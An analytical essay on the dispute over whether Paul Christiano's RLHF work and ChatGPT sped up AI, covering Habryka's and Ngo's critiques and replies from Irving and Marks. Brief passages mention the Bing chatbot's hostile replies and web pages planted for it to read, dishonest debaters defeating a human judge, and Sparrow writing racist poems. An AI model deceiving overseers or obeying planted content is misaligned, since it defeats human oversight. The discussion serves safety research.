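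Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model to produce actions that people rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, partly because people cannot easily evaluate consequences and partly because a powerful system might behave well until nobody could stop it. He wanted to work on remedies. But he recalls that before 2017, most researchers he talked to weren't interested in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

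At OpenAI, Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project, in 2017, trained simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A prototype with a language model the same year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who shared Christiano's interest in language models, started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and they refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team began to apply it to OpenAI's products, and their work led to InstructGPT. Christiano is a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, but he left OpenAI about a year before it appeared and almost two years before the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

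### His case for the work

Christiano mainly argues that safety researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Few people will care about a subtle way that RLHF might fail if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail that way. Researchers can also learn more from a working system than from arguing about an imaginary one. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need many of the same technical ingredients. Even if the eventual solution looks nothing like RLHF, somebody will need experience in turning alignment theory into working software.

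Christiano gave several reasons to think that his work's side effect on capabilities was small. He said RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning (training on examples of good answers, as in the supervised step) worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more in future, but by then other people would have had every reason to develop it. More generally, he expected safety research to account for little of the total progress in AI, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up AI. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this presumption.

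He also doubted that it was wise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against new ones. He argued that faster progress afterwards would partly cancel out any delay.

The body of the post does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The omission is surprising because the post argues that RLHF mattered little to revenue. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, faulted Christiano for this in the comments on *What just happened?*, as part of a wider criticism of alignment research at AI companies.

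### A few days

Christiano added a footnote to the post long after publishing it, because readers had interpreted his argument in very different ways. In it, he said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

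The percentage is consistent with the number of days, since 0.3% of four years (1,461 days) is 4.4 days. At 0.2%, it would be about three days, and at 0.5%, about a week.

A few tenths of a percent is a lot for one person. If the 23,882 authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 had contributed equally to progress, each would have accounted for about 0.004%, so Christiano credited himself with roughly 70 times an equal share. His ranking is compatible with his percentage. If he was 100th and contributed 0.3%, the top 100 together contributed at least 30%, which is high but possible in a field where a few laboratories did much of the important work. This check is rough, since individuals' counterfactual effects need not add up to total progress.

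Turning 0.3% into days requires the further assumption that four days gained by 2020 are still four days gained when powerful AI arrives. The gain would be smaller if other researchers would have caught up in the meantime, and larger if the work attracted money that sped up later research. Christiano doesn't explain how he allowed for either possibility. His estimate also covers only his own involvement, and the effect of everyone's work on RLHF would be larger.

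In the footnote, Christiano partly retracts the tone of the original post. He writes that "in some sense this is a big acceleration" and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant. He still did not think that bringing the public reaction to ChatGPT forward by a week was a major harm, partly because so little happened in a typical week of 2018 to reduce the danger from AI.

In reply to a commenter, he also said it was reasonable to expect people to underestimate the risks of their own work, because they become attached to it and because the people least worried about a line of research are the most likely to take it up. He therefore favoured outside scrutiny, and commenters in the same discussion gave his work a good deal of it.

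### The exchange with Habryka

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little to revenue. ChatGPT had just been a huge success, and he thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between it and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, doing as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

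Habryka also recalled warning in earlier arguments that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He remembered Christiano replying that this was unlikely, because otherwise people more interested in capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka admitted he might be misremembering. If his memory was right, Christiano had underestimated the side effect in advance, relying on an argument that fails whenever capabilities researchers overlook something.

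Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He listed other things that had affected investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising effectiveness of transformers. He thought that if each deserved credit on this scale, the effects would add up to far more than the variation that needed explaining.

Habryka then explained that he was counting AI investment very broadly. He guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, most of it inside large companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount. He considered this share plausible for by far the biggest AI product in years.

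$10 billion is 2% to 5% of all investment, and Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree with that figure. His worry about effects adding up was also partly mistaken. One participant pointed out that if 100 independent causes each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, they partly cancel, and their combined effect is typically $100 billion rather than $1 trillion. Many events can therefore each deserve credit for $10 billion.

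Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment caused by ChatGPT | About 2–5% of the total | About 2–5% of the total |
| How much this money advances powerful AI | No adjustment for where it goes | 3–5 times as much per dollar as other AI investment |
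| How long the increase lasts | 1–2 weeks' speed-up from a 2–5% increase in investment, under a week if it lasts only one year | Probably leads to further investment |
| Competition between companies | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect |
| Total speed-up | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The multiplier in the second row explains much of the gap. Habryka thought that a good part of the new money would go directly into building very capable general systems, whereas a lot of ordinary AI investment pays for applications that do little to advance them. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks came from the further investment and the risk of a more intense race, for which he gave no separate figures. He called his multiplier hugely uncertain.

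The total is uncertain too. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated. If four large companies invested $50 billion each, every one of them could pay for about 55,000 extra people, compared with existing workforces of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together, and $10 billion is 20% of that smaller total. But a total that leaves out less relevant spending already includes part of the adjustment Habryka makes with his multiplier, so applying the full multiplier as well would count that part twice.

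Christiano preferred to ask how much sooner the investment came because of ChatGPT. He thought people had badly underestimated language models since GPT-3 and would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, and GPT-4 would have appeared on the same date and caused the same excitement without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT could hardly have brought powerful AI forward by more than 15 weeks. Even for Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks to be correct, more than half of subsequent progress would have to depend on that excitement. For Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, the share would have to be between 7% and 27%.

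Habryka could reply that GPT-4 might not have caused the same excitement without a popular chatbot to put it in. Christiano thought this kind of disagreement went beyond AI. He tended to think underlying conditions determine how a technology develops, while Habryka saw more room for chance and individual decisions. A researcher who shares Christiano's view will generally estimate a smaller effect for any one person, including themselves.

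The two men's figures also do not all measure the same thing. The "few days" in the footnote are for Christiano's work up to 2020, while the weeks are for the release of a product that other people built. If half of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF, which Christiano did not accept, Habryka's estimate implies 4 to 8 weeks for the method as a whole, and Christiano's share would be smaller.

### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

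Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good dialogues. He attributed its success to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people knew how good the models had become. The underlying model had also improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT was based on, so RLHF was not the only difference.

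The best-known evidence against him is Ouyang and colleagues' finding that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model had gone through both supervised training and RLHF, and the large one through neither. The result suggests that training on human feedback can help users more than a hundredfold increase in size, but it does not show whether the supervised training or the RLHF made the difference. *What just happened?* uses this result against Christiano and describes the large model as one with supervised training, but according to the text of the InstructGPT paper, it was GPT-3.

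The paper by Ouyang and colleagues contains a less famous but more useful figure. Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only the supervised training. If RLHF had added nothing, the figure would have been around 50%. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time over GPT-3 without any such training, and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions.

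In OpenAI's own tests, supervised training did not work quite as well as Christiano's "nearly" suggests. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, has suggested that the result for the small model was probably inflated, because the researchers had trained the models to please the same contractors who judged them. But Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had produced none of the training data, and these people preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A bigger problem is that InstructGPT received more human help. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts with example answers, while InstructGPT learned from those and from rankings for about 33,000 more prompts. To test Christiano's claim properly, OpenAI would have had to spend the additional effort on more and better examples for the supervised model. A preference rate also measures only how often people prefer one answer,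 not how much more they like it or how much more they would pay for it.

In 2022, users of OpenAI's models could also compare text-davinci-002, which the company had trained by supervised learning on outputs that people rated highly, with the later text-davinci-003, which it had trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. One commenter who worked with the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better.

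This evidence has weaknesses on both sides. The original GPT-3 was an older model than the other two, so the large step that the first commenter noticed was not due to supervised training alone. Text-davinci-002 was trained on the best-rated answers of earlier models, which is also a way of using human feedback, and some participants in the discussion called it a kind of reinforcement learning. OpenAI might not have had this substitute without its researchers' work on human feedback.

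Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023 and also known as Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka relied on a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. Other participants thought that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. One pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002. The chatbot could also search the web, and users were planting pages for it to find. It is weak evidence about what careful supervised training can do, because it is a single product and outsiders had to guess how it was trained.

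One commenter tentatively suggested that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent its worst ones, which would fit most of these observations. Someone who asks for five answers and picks the best would then hardly notice the difference, while a large company worried about its reputation might refuse to release the model without RLHF. If this is correct, Christiano was wrong to judge RLHF's commercial importance by average quality.

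On balance, Christiano probably underestimated how much RLHF added, and Habryka was wrong to treat it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The evidence isn't precise enough to tell whether RLHF deserves a tenth or half of the credit for ChatGPT.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano was sure that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have developed RLHF or something equally good.

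Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial use. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano. According to him, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set one up between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had trained a chatbot with RLHF, but under Irving, who had led the early work at OpenAI, so this doesn't really answer the objection. Habryka put the period at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes the absence of independent teams stronger evidence for his objection.

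It is still not proof. Christiano could reply that other companies didn't hurry because the method was not yet worth much to them, or because they could copy OpenAI's published work when they needed it. If rivals know someone else is developing a method, their inactivity does not show what they would have done otherwise.

A different commenter used the argument against Christiano, saying that if others would have done the work anyway, his research achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, he was responsible for the harm it led to. The first half of this is a fair test of any appeal to replaceability. An author who discounts the harm because the work was replaceable has to discount the benefit by the same factor, unless there is some reason to treat them differently.

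Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". Most research in science and engineering only brings forward what someone else would have found later, but few people conclude that such research has no effect. He also rejected the second half of the dilemma, because a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano's reason for treating benefits and harms differently was that they arrive at different times. His team worked on RLHF before it was worth much money. Safety researchers could start on the next problem immediately, whereas companies would have developed the method themselves by the time they needed it. He also thought it was useful to steer companies away from a collection of improvised fixes and towards a relatively clean method that lets them change what the model is rewarded for.

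Invented dates can illustrate the first reason. Suppose that Christiano's work made RLHF available in 2018, that it became commercially valuable in 2021, and that others would otherwise have developed it in 2022. His work then gave safety researchers four extra years to use RLHF, but gave companies only one extra year of commercial use. That others would have developed RLHF anyway reduces both the benefit and the harm of his work, but it reduces the harm more.

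However, Christiano conceded elsewhere in the discussion that most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with models as weak as GPT-3, which weakens this argument. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He said he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on approaches suited to smaller models, and he called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

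In the invented example, if the follow-up research only became possible in 2021, the first three years of the safety researchers' head start were much less useful. For that research, they gained one year, the same as the companies. They still had the engineering experience and a better idea of what RLHF could do. Christiano named both among the benefits but did not estimate their size, whereas he estimated the harm in days.

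He also thought his critics were focusing on the wrong work. In his opinion, the strongest argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all, not that they had worked on RLHF. He counts both in his footnote.

### Does delay store up faster progress?

Christiano argued that even if RLHF did speed up AI, avoiding it would not have gained much useful time. Without RLHF, people would have continued to underestimate what language models could do, leaving unused potential that safety researchers call an overhang. Once people realised their mistake, they would have invested quickly, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt.

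Christiano illustrated this with the cost of training. He would much rather the first AI systems that transform the economy cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion and gets a spectacular result may quickly be able to spend ten times as much. A company that has spent $10 billion would need $100 billion for the same step and would have to wait for somebody to build the chips, data centres and power stations. If spending starts to rise early, later increases are therefore slower.

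The pace matters because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so a month at that stage is worth more than a month in 2018. He concluded that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of a delay. For example, if avoiding RLHF had delayed AI by four weeks and faster progress later had made up three, the net delay would have been one week, and researchers would also have had less time with the most informative systems.

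When a commenter objected that it would be better not to rush at all, Christiano replied that he wanted researchers to do whatever was most useful for alignment, and was not proposing to speed up AI in order to use up the overhang. He thought some of the resulting capability gains would do less damage than they seemed to.

Christiano's overhang argument is in tension with his claim that RLHF mattered little to revenue. RLHF can only have reduced the overhang much if it made people notice the models' abilities and invest sooner. If it had little effect on investment, it did little harm but also did little to reduce the overhang. He can consistently offer the overhang argument as a fallback in case his first argument fails, but giving him full credit for both would mean assuming that RLHF had both a small and a large effect on investment.

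The overhang argument also assumes that some resource, usually hardware, stays scarce whatever researchers do. But investors who are impressed by a chatbot pay for more chips and more research. According to *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT brought some of this investment forward, it increased the supply of hardware that was supposed to limit later progress. Ngo adds that safety researchers have found similar reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, and that if they succeed with all of them, nothing is left to slow later progress.

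By 2026, safety researchers disagreed about how well the argument had held up. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, considers most of Christiano's defence sound but wrote that the arguments about overhangs seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter defended them, saying everyone agrees that early work on capabilities makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and the question is how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous. The commenter argued that if AI reaches that point earlier, less computing power will exist, so even AI systems that improve their own software would do so more slowly, but acknowledged that the argument could fail if impressive products led to enough extra investment in hardware.

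A third participant thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, because AI seemed likely to start improving itself just when companies were adding hardware fastest. If so, the earlier start used up little of the overhang before it mattered, and little offset the weeks lost to ChatGPT. Christiano could not have known this in January 2023. But he had discounted most of the harm of acceleration based on a forecast of hardware and investment over many years, which was at least as uncertain as his guess of a few days.

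## The 2026 dispute over alignment research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

Richard Ngo thinks Christiano's way of defending his work was common among safety researchers and did a lot of damage. In his 2026 essay *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic played a major part in speeding up AI, and that many of them talked themselves into it. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, includes himself in this criticism. He writes that prestige was a large part of why he went to OpenAI. When he reread an old forum post about safety researchers and the AI companies, he found he had downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

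### A choice of counterfactuals

Safety researchers often justify a project by its counterfactual effect, assuming that everyone else would carry on as before. Ngo objects that nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so researchers can choose among many plausible stories. Someone who wants to help build a better chatbot can assume that a rival would soon build it anyway, so helping does little harm. If that seems doubtful, they can argue that safety research needs better chatbots to study, or that faster progress today might prevent a more dangerous jump later. None of these arguments is absurd, and any one of them is enough to justify taking the job.

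Ngo compares such a researcher to an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The plan depends on what other investors do, and many of them are thinking the same way. The investor also makes the bubble bigger by buying in.

These arguments can also build on each other. Christiano defended RLHF as a step towards research on the hard parts of alignment. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, then defended larger models partly as a step towards better research on human feedback. Together, these arguments allow training a larger language model to count as alignment work without anyone having to show that the research on the hard parts happened. Ngo thinks colleagues did not challenge weak steps in the reasoning because they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and preferred to assume good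 faith.

Ngo calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". He does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world, since that would require the kind of estimate he distrusts. He concludes that people with this tendency should not have much power. An earlier essay, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, objects that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases and that looking for their particular causes is more useful. For example, a safety researcher whose method ends up in a product may simply have misjudged the market.

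### WebGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant

By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him describing it as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. According to Ngo, ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and used RLHF, and ChatGPT dropped the browsing, which had been unreliable.

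The safety argument for WebGPT was weak even without hindsight. Looking things up makes a model more capable by making it more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more honest. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, but did not work on WebGPT, recalls telling everyone involved that the argument was obviously not a good reason to expect a safety benefit. If that memory is right, the researchers had heard the objection before they finished the work.

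Ngo's main example at DeepMind is Geoffrey Irving, who joined from OpenAI in 2019. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which describes Irving urging his new colleagues to catch up on language models. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started the project that became Gopher. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper described the work as improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". Ngo says the work was important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. He quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

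Building Sparrow also produced a safety finding. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalls that Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but readily produced racist poems once the team taught it to write poetry. Irving gives this as one reason he doubts that good behaviour will carry over to situations unlike those in training. The team needed a working chatbot to make this finding, though the finding may not have been worth the help Sparrow gave to Gemini.

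Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) than the company's own approach of training agents by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Ngo suspects that this was insincere, because anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). His inference seems weak, because RLHF makes limited adjustments to a model that has already learned from human writing. A researcher could reasonably accept RLHF and still fear an agent that had learned everything by trial and error.

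Anthropic's first paper, "A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment", described the goal of training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and argued that highly capable general models were now available to study, so it was time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo replies that Anthropic had to invent an assistant to align, rather than correct an existing one, and the result was the predecessor of Claude. He thinks including "helpful" among the goals erased the distinction between alignment and capability, since a more capable assistant is usually more helpful. He says he does not know which of the paper's authors were sincere.

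Ngo also argues that little of the research these projects were meant to prepare for was ever done. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and then OpenAI, had presented RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither made much progress.

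Irving describes one result that deserves more credit than this suggests. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, ran debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving says there is still no good solution, and he expects the same problem to affect other methods of scalable oversight. The experiment found this serious obstacle using human debaters and did not require a language model.

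### What Ngo took back

Ngo originally contrasted outsiders who had kept dangerous ideas to themselves with Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. Ngo thinks this OpenAI paper, on how language models improve with scale, did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that his claim was an inference from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. He retracted it, though he still found it hard to see how the paper could have come out against Amodei's wishes.

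He had inferred a motive from an outcome, as he does elsewhere in the essay. In an earlier passage, he still treats the paper's release as some evidence that Amodei was not following a sensible plan, but that evidence is weaker if OpenAI waited six months and Amodei wanted to wait longer.

Ngo later made a concession that matters more to the case against Christiano. A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, had very much liked one of OpenAI's early papers on RLHF. Another identified it as a follow-up paper about summarising text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers expected their method to break down if they pushed it too hard, and then measured how much it did. Ngo wrote that this moved him a little towards seeing the work as "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight.

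Mallaby writes that Christiano, Amodei and Irving favoured the aggressive scaling that started a race, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, according to a footnote by Ngo. Christiano's 2023 post is still the fullest source for the rest of his side.

### Irving's unease

Irving had publicly acknowledged the side effect two years before Ngo's essay. In April 2024, after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, he joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that technical safety work in companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

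He seems to have been uneasy because he could not be sure the argument held for his own work. He calls it a personal relief to do something he is confident is good overall. At a company, he had to trust that the benefits outweighed a harm he could not measure, while, in his words, market forces put constant pressure on everyone to choose speed over caution.

Irving admits the side effect without playing it down, which few authors in the earlier cases did. But he does not estimate its size or say whether Gopher or Sparrow did more good than harm. He also left because he thought that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few technical researchers worked close to policy.

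By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview in 2026, Irving thought that many of the safety researchers still at AI companies were wrong to stay. He gave the interview before Ngo published his essay, so he was not replying to Ngo. Irving's reason was that the companies already have many such researchers, so each additional one achieves less there than in a government or a nonprofit. He advised researchers not to think of themselves as the only person pursuing a particular agenda, because the company would probably get some of the work done without them. Other researchers have excused staying on the grounds that they are replaceable, but Irving treats this as a reason to leave, since someone who is easy to replace does little good by staying, as well as little harm.

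### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the comments that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that in Christiano's position he would have made the same choices. He thought that if this policy had made things worse, he should abandon it rather than argue that this time would be different. But he did not think Ngo had shown this, because Ngo described the acceleration in detail and seemed to assume that the benefits were close to zero.

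Marks considers some acceleration unavoidable. He argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so progress on alignment will almost always make the products easier to sell. He adds that AI companies still compete far more on intelligence than on anything else.

Marks then lists ways the situation is better than it might have been. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks with no simple test of success, such as investigating how another AI system behaves. He thinks these advantages are probably due in large part to the decision to build AI from language models.

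These are real advantages, but Marks does not show how much alignment researchers contributed to them. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. Other commenters argued that companies would have fixed the obvious problems anyway, because a badly behaved model is hard to sell. If so, others would have produced the benefits of commercially useful safety work about as readily as its harms. Ngo declined to give an estimate because he thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

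Marks makes a stronger point about the order of research. Ngo had criticised Christiano for working on RLHF when he was more interested in ambitious methods. If a team had gone straight to training models through debate and found that they improved, it could not have told whether debate had helped or whether the models had simply benefited from human ratings, as they would have with RLHF. Comparing a new method with a simple one is normal scientific practice. But this only justifies using RLHF in an experiment, and a team could have made the comparison without preparing RLHF for commercial products.

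The two men also argued by analogy with the First World War. Ngo described a world of growing arms factories in which many of the most important people have a banner reading "SAFETY" over their desks. Marks replied that some safety researchers are more like medics, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army. Ngo liked the engineer comparison but argued that if the new weapons are impressive enough to attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, the engineers may have made the war worse even if they are right that each shell kills fewer civilians.

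To check his own motives, Marks asks whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know his results. If so, he is probably not working mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits he has published less recently, which he calls "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work is dull, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. Ngo thinks this difficulty comes from choosing work that helps the product.

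Marks's test can reveal loyalty to an employer, but it is poor at detecting capability side effects. A researcher who gladly publishes a method that improves everyone's models would pass the test while speeding up the whole field.

He also describes an indirect effect that authors could easily miss. When alignment work improves a product, the company can usually assign it to staff with no particular interest in safety. A safety researcher who takes it on may therefore free a colleague to work on capabilities, even if the work itself adds little to what the model can do.

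### No credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague thought Ngo had underestimated how hard his advice is to follow. At a retreat in early 2023, members of ACS discussed several ways to make language models more capable. One was to give models a space to write down their thoughts. Others concerned the software around a model and why models were bad at acting as agents. ACS did not write any of this up and went back to theory.

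Kulveit complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks if ACS had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money between 2023 and 2025, though its funding improved in 2026. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many safety researchers admire for the way he left OpenAI and warned the public about AI. Someone with more foresight might never have joined OpenAI, and few people would have heard of them.

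Such restraint is hard to reward because it is hard to verify. One commenter said that anyone can claim not to have done something. Another noted that outsiders usually cannot tell people who turn down jobs at AI companies from people who could not get one.

One proposed solution is for researchers to publish a hash of each idea they withhold. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. If somebody else publishes the same idea, the first researcher could release their text to prove that they had it earlier. A commenter who had considered this decided it was too much work, because a note specific enough to be convincing takes a lot of writing or even experiments.

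A hash would also prove only that the researcher had the idea. The benefit of keeping quiet, like the harm of publishing, depends on how soon others would find the idea. Kulveit calls the ACS ideas "clear low-hanging" ones, which suggests that others were likely to find them soon and that keeping quiet gained little time.

Ngo praises a researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in writing before it answers) more than a year before it became popular. He understands that she did not publicise it widely because she was worried about speeding up AI. Another commenter had urged EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, to keep quiet about the same technique, but was later unsure whether this had made any difference or was worth doing again.

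If funders and employers ignore restraint, though, researchers will be rewarded only for the side effects they cause. Marks points out a related bias: people looking back on their careers tend to favour action, because the results of doing something are easier to see than the results of not doing it. One commenter therefore suggested counting the harm of work that people did publish, like a tax on pollution. This would avoid rewarding people for ideas nobody has seen, but someone would still have to estimate the harm.

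### What would show bad faith

Ngo's examples support the claim that work done as alignment research later helped companies build chatbots, but they are much weaker evidence about what the researchers believed. Researchers can be sincere and still reason badly, as may have happened with WebGPT, or make a reasonable bet that turns out badly.

Ngo writes that very little distinguishes OpenAI's papers on RLHF from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have produced. If so, readers cannot tell from the papers which kind of person wrote them. A reader who thinks a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or rationalising, and would have written the same paper either way, should still think so after reading it. To change those odds, the reader would need evidence of behaviour that is more likely in one case than the other.

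Records from the time could provide such evidence, and a few have already come to light, though mostly second-hand:

| Record from the time | What it could show | What people have reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plans written before a project | Whether the team foresaw the capability gain and weighed it | Irving says he wrote a document in early 2019 arguing that language is enough to reach AGI |
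| Reasons given before the outcome was known | Whether the safety argument came first or was added later | Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values |
| Colleagues' objections and the replies | Whether the team engaged with the best counterargument | A former colleague recalls objecting to the reasoning behind WebGPT |
| Decisions to delay or withhold | Whether researchers gave anything up because of their concern | OpenAI held the scaling-laws paper for about six months, and Anthropic did not release Claude before ChatGPT |
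| The same argument in a later decision | Whether people applied it when it was inconvenient | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned of unused computing power, then planned to raise money for chip factories |

Irving's document shows how much a record can settle. If he expected in 2019 that language models would lead to AGI, he can hardly have thought that helping DeepMind build them was unimportant for capabilities. He may still have believed that it was worth it. Finding out would require knowing whether he weighed the benefits against the acceleration at the time, and what he expected DeepMind to do without him.

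The Altman case is probably the most damaging, because his later plans conflicted with his earlier argument. Ngo heard Altman argue in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help prevent a dangerous surplus of computing power. When Ngo later learned of the plans for chip factories, which would add computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman could also have changed his mind, and a dated explanation of the change would help show whether he had. The case provides little evidence about the researchers who worked for him.

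Even complete records would not rule out motivated reasoning. Kunda's account implies that people who reason this way usually believe their own conclusions, so their private notes may be as confident as their public statements. The notes would be more revealing if they showed how the researchers treated unwelcome evidence, such as whether they dropped a project when its safety argument failed.

### Stating the reasons in advance

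Ngo's main remedy for self-deception is to create such records deliberately. He wants people who make complicated decisions to publicly state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. If events disprove one, the person should either admit it or explain publicly why the decision now rests on something else. He prefers statements from individuals because no one person has to answer for a group's statement.

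He gives Anthropic as an example. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that the company not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when it began to do so.

The remedy could also have helped Christiano. If he had written in 2018 that his RLHF work depended on methods such as debate working with fairly small models, he and his critics would have had a clear point at which to reconsider when that turned out to be wrong. Instead, they were still arguing in 2023 about how much the work had mattered.

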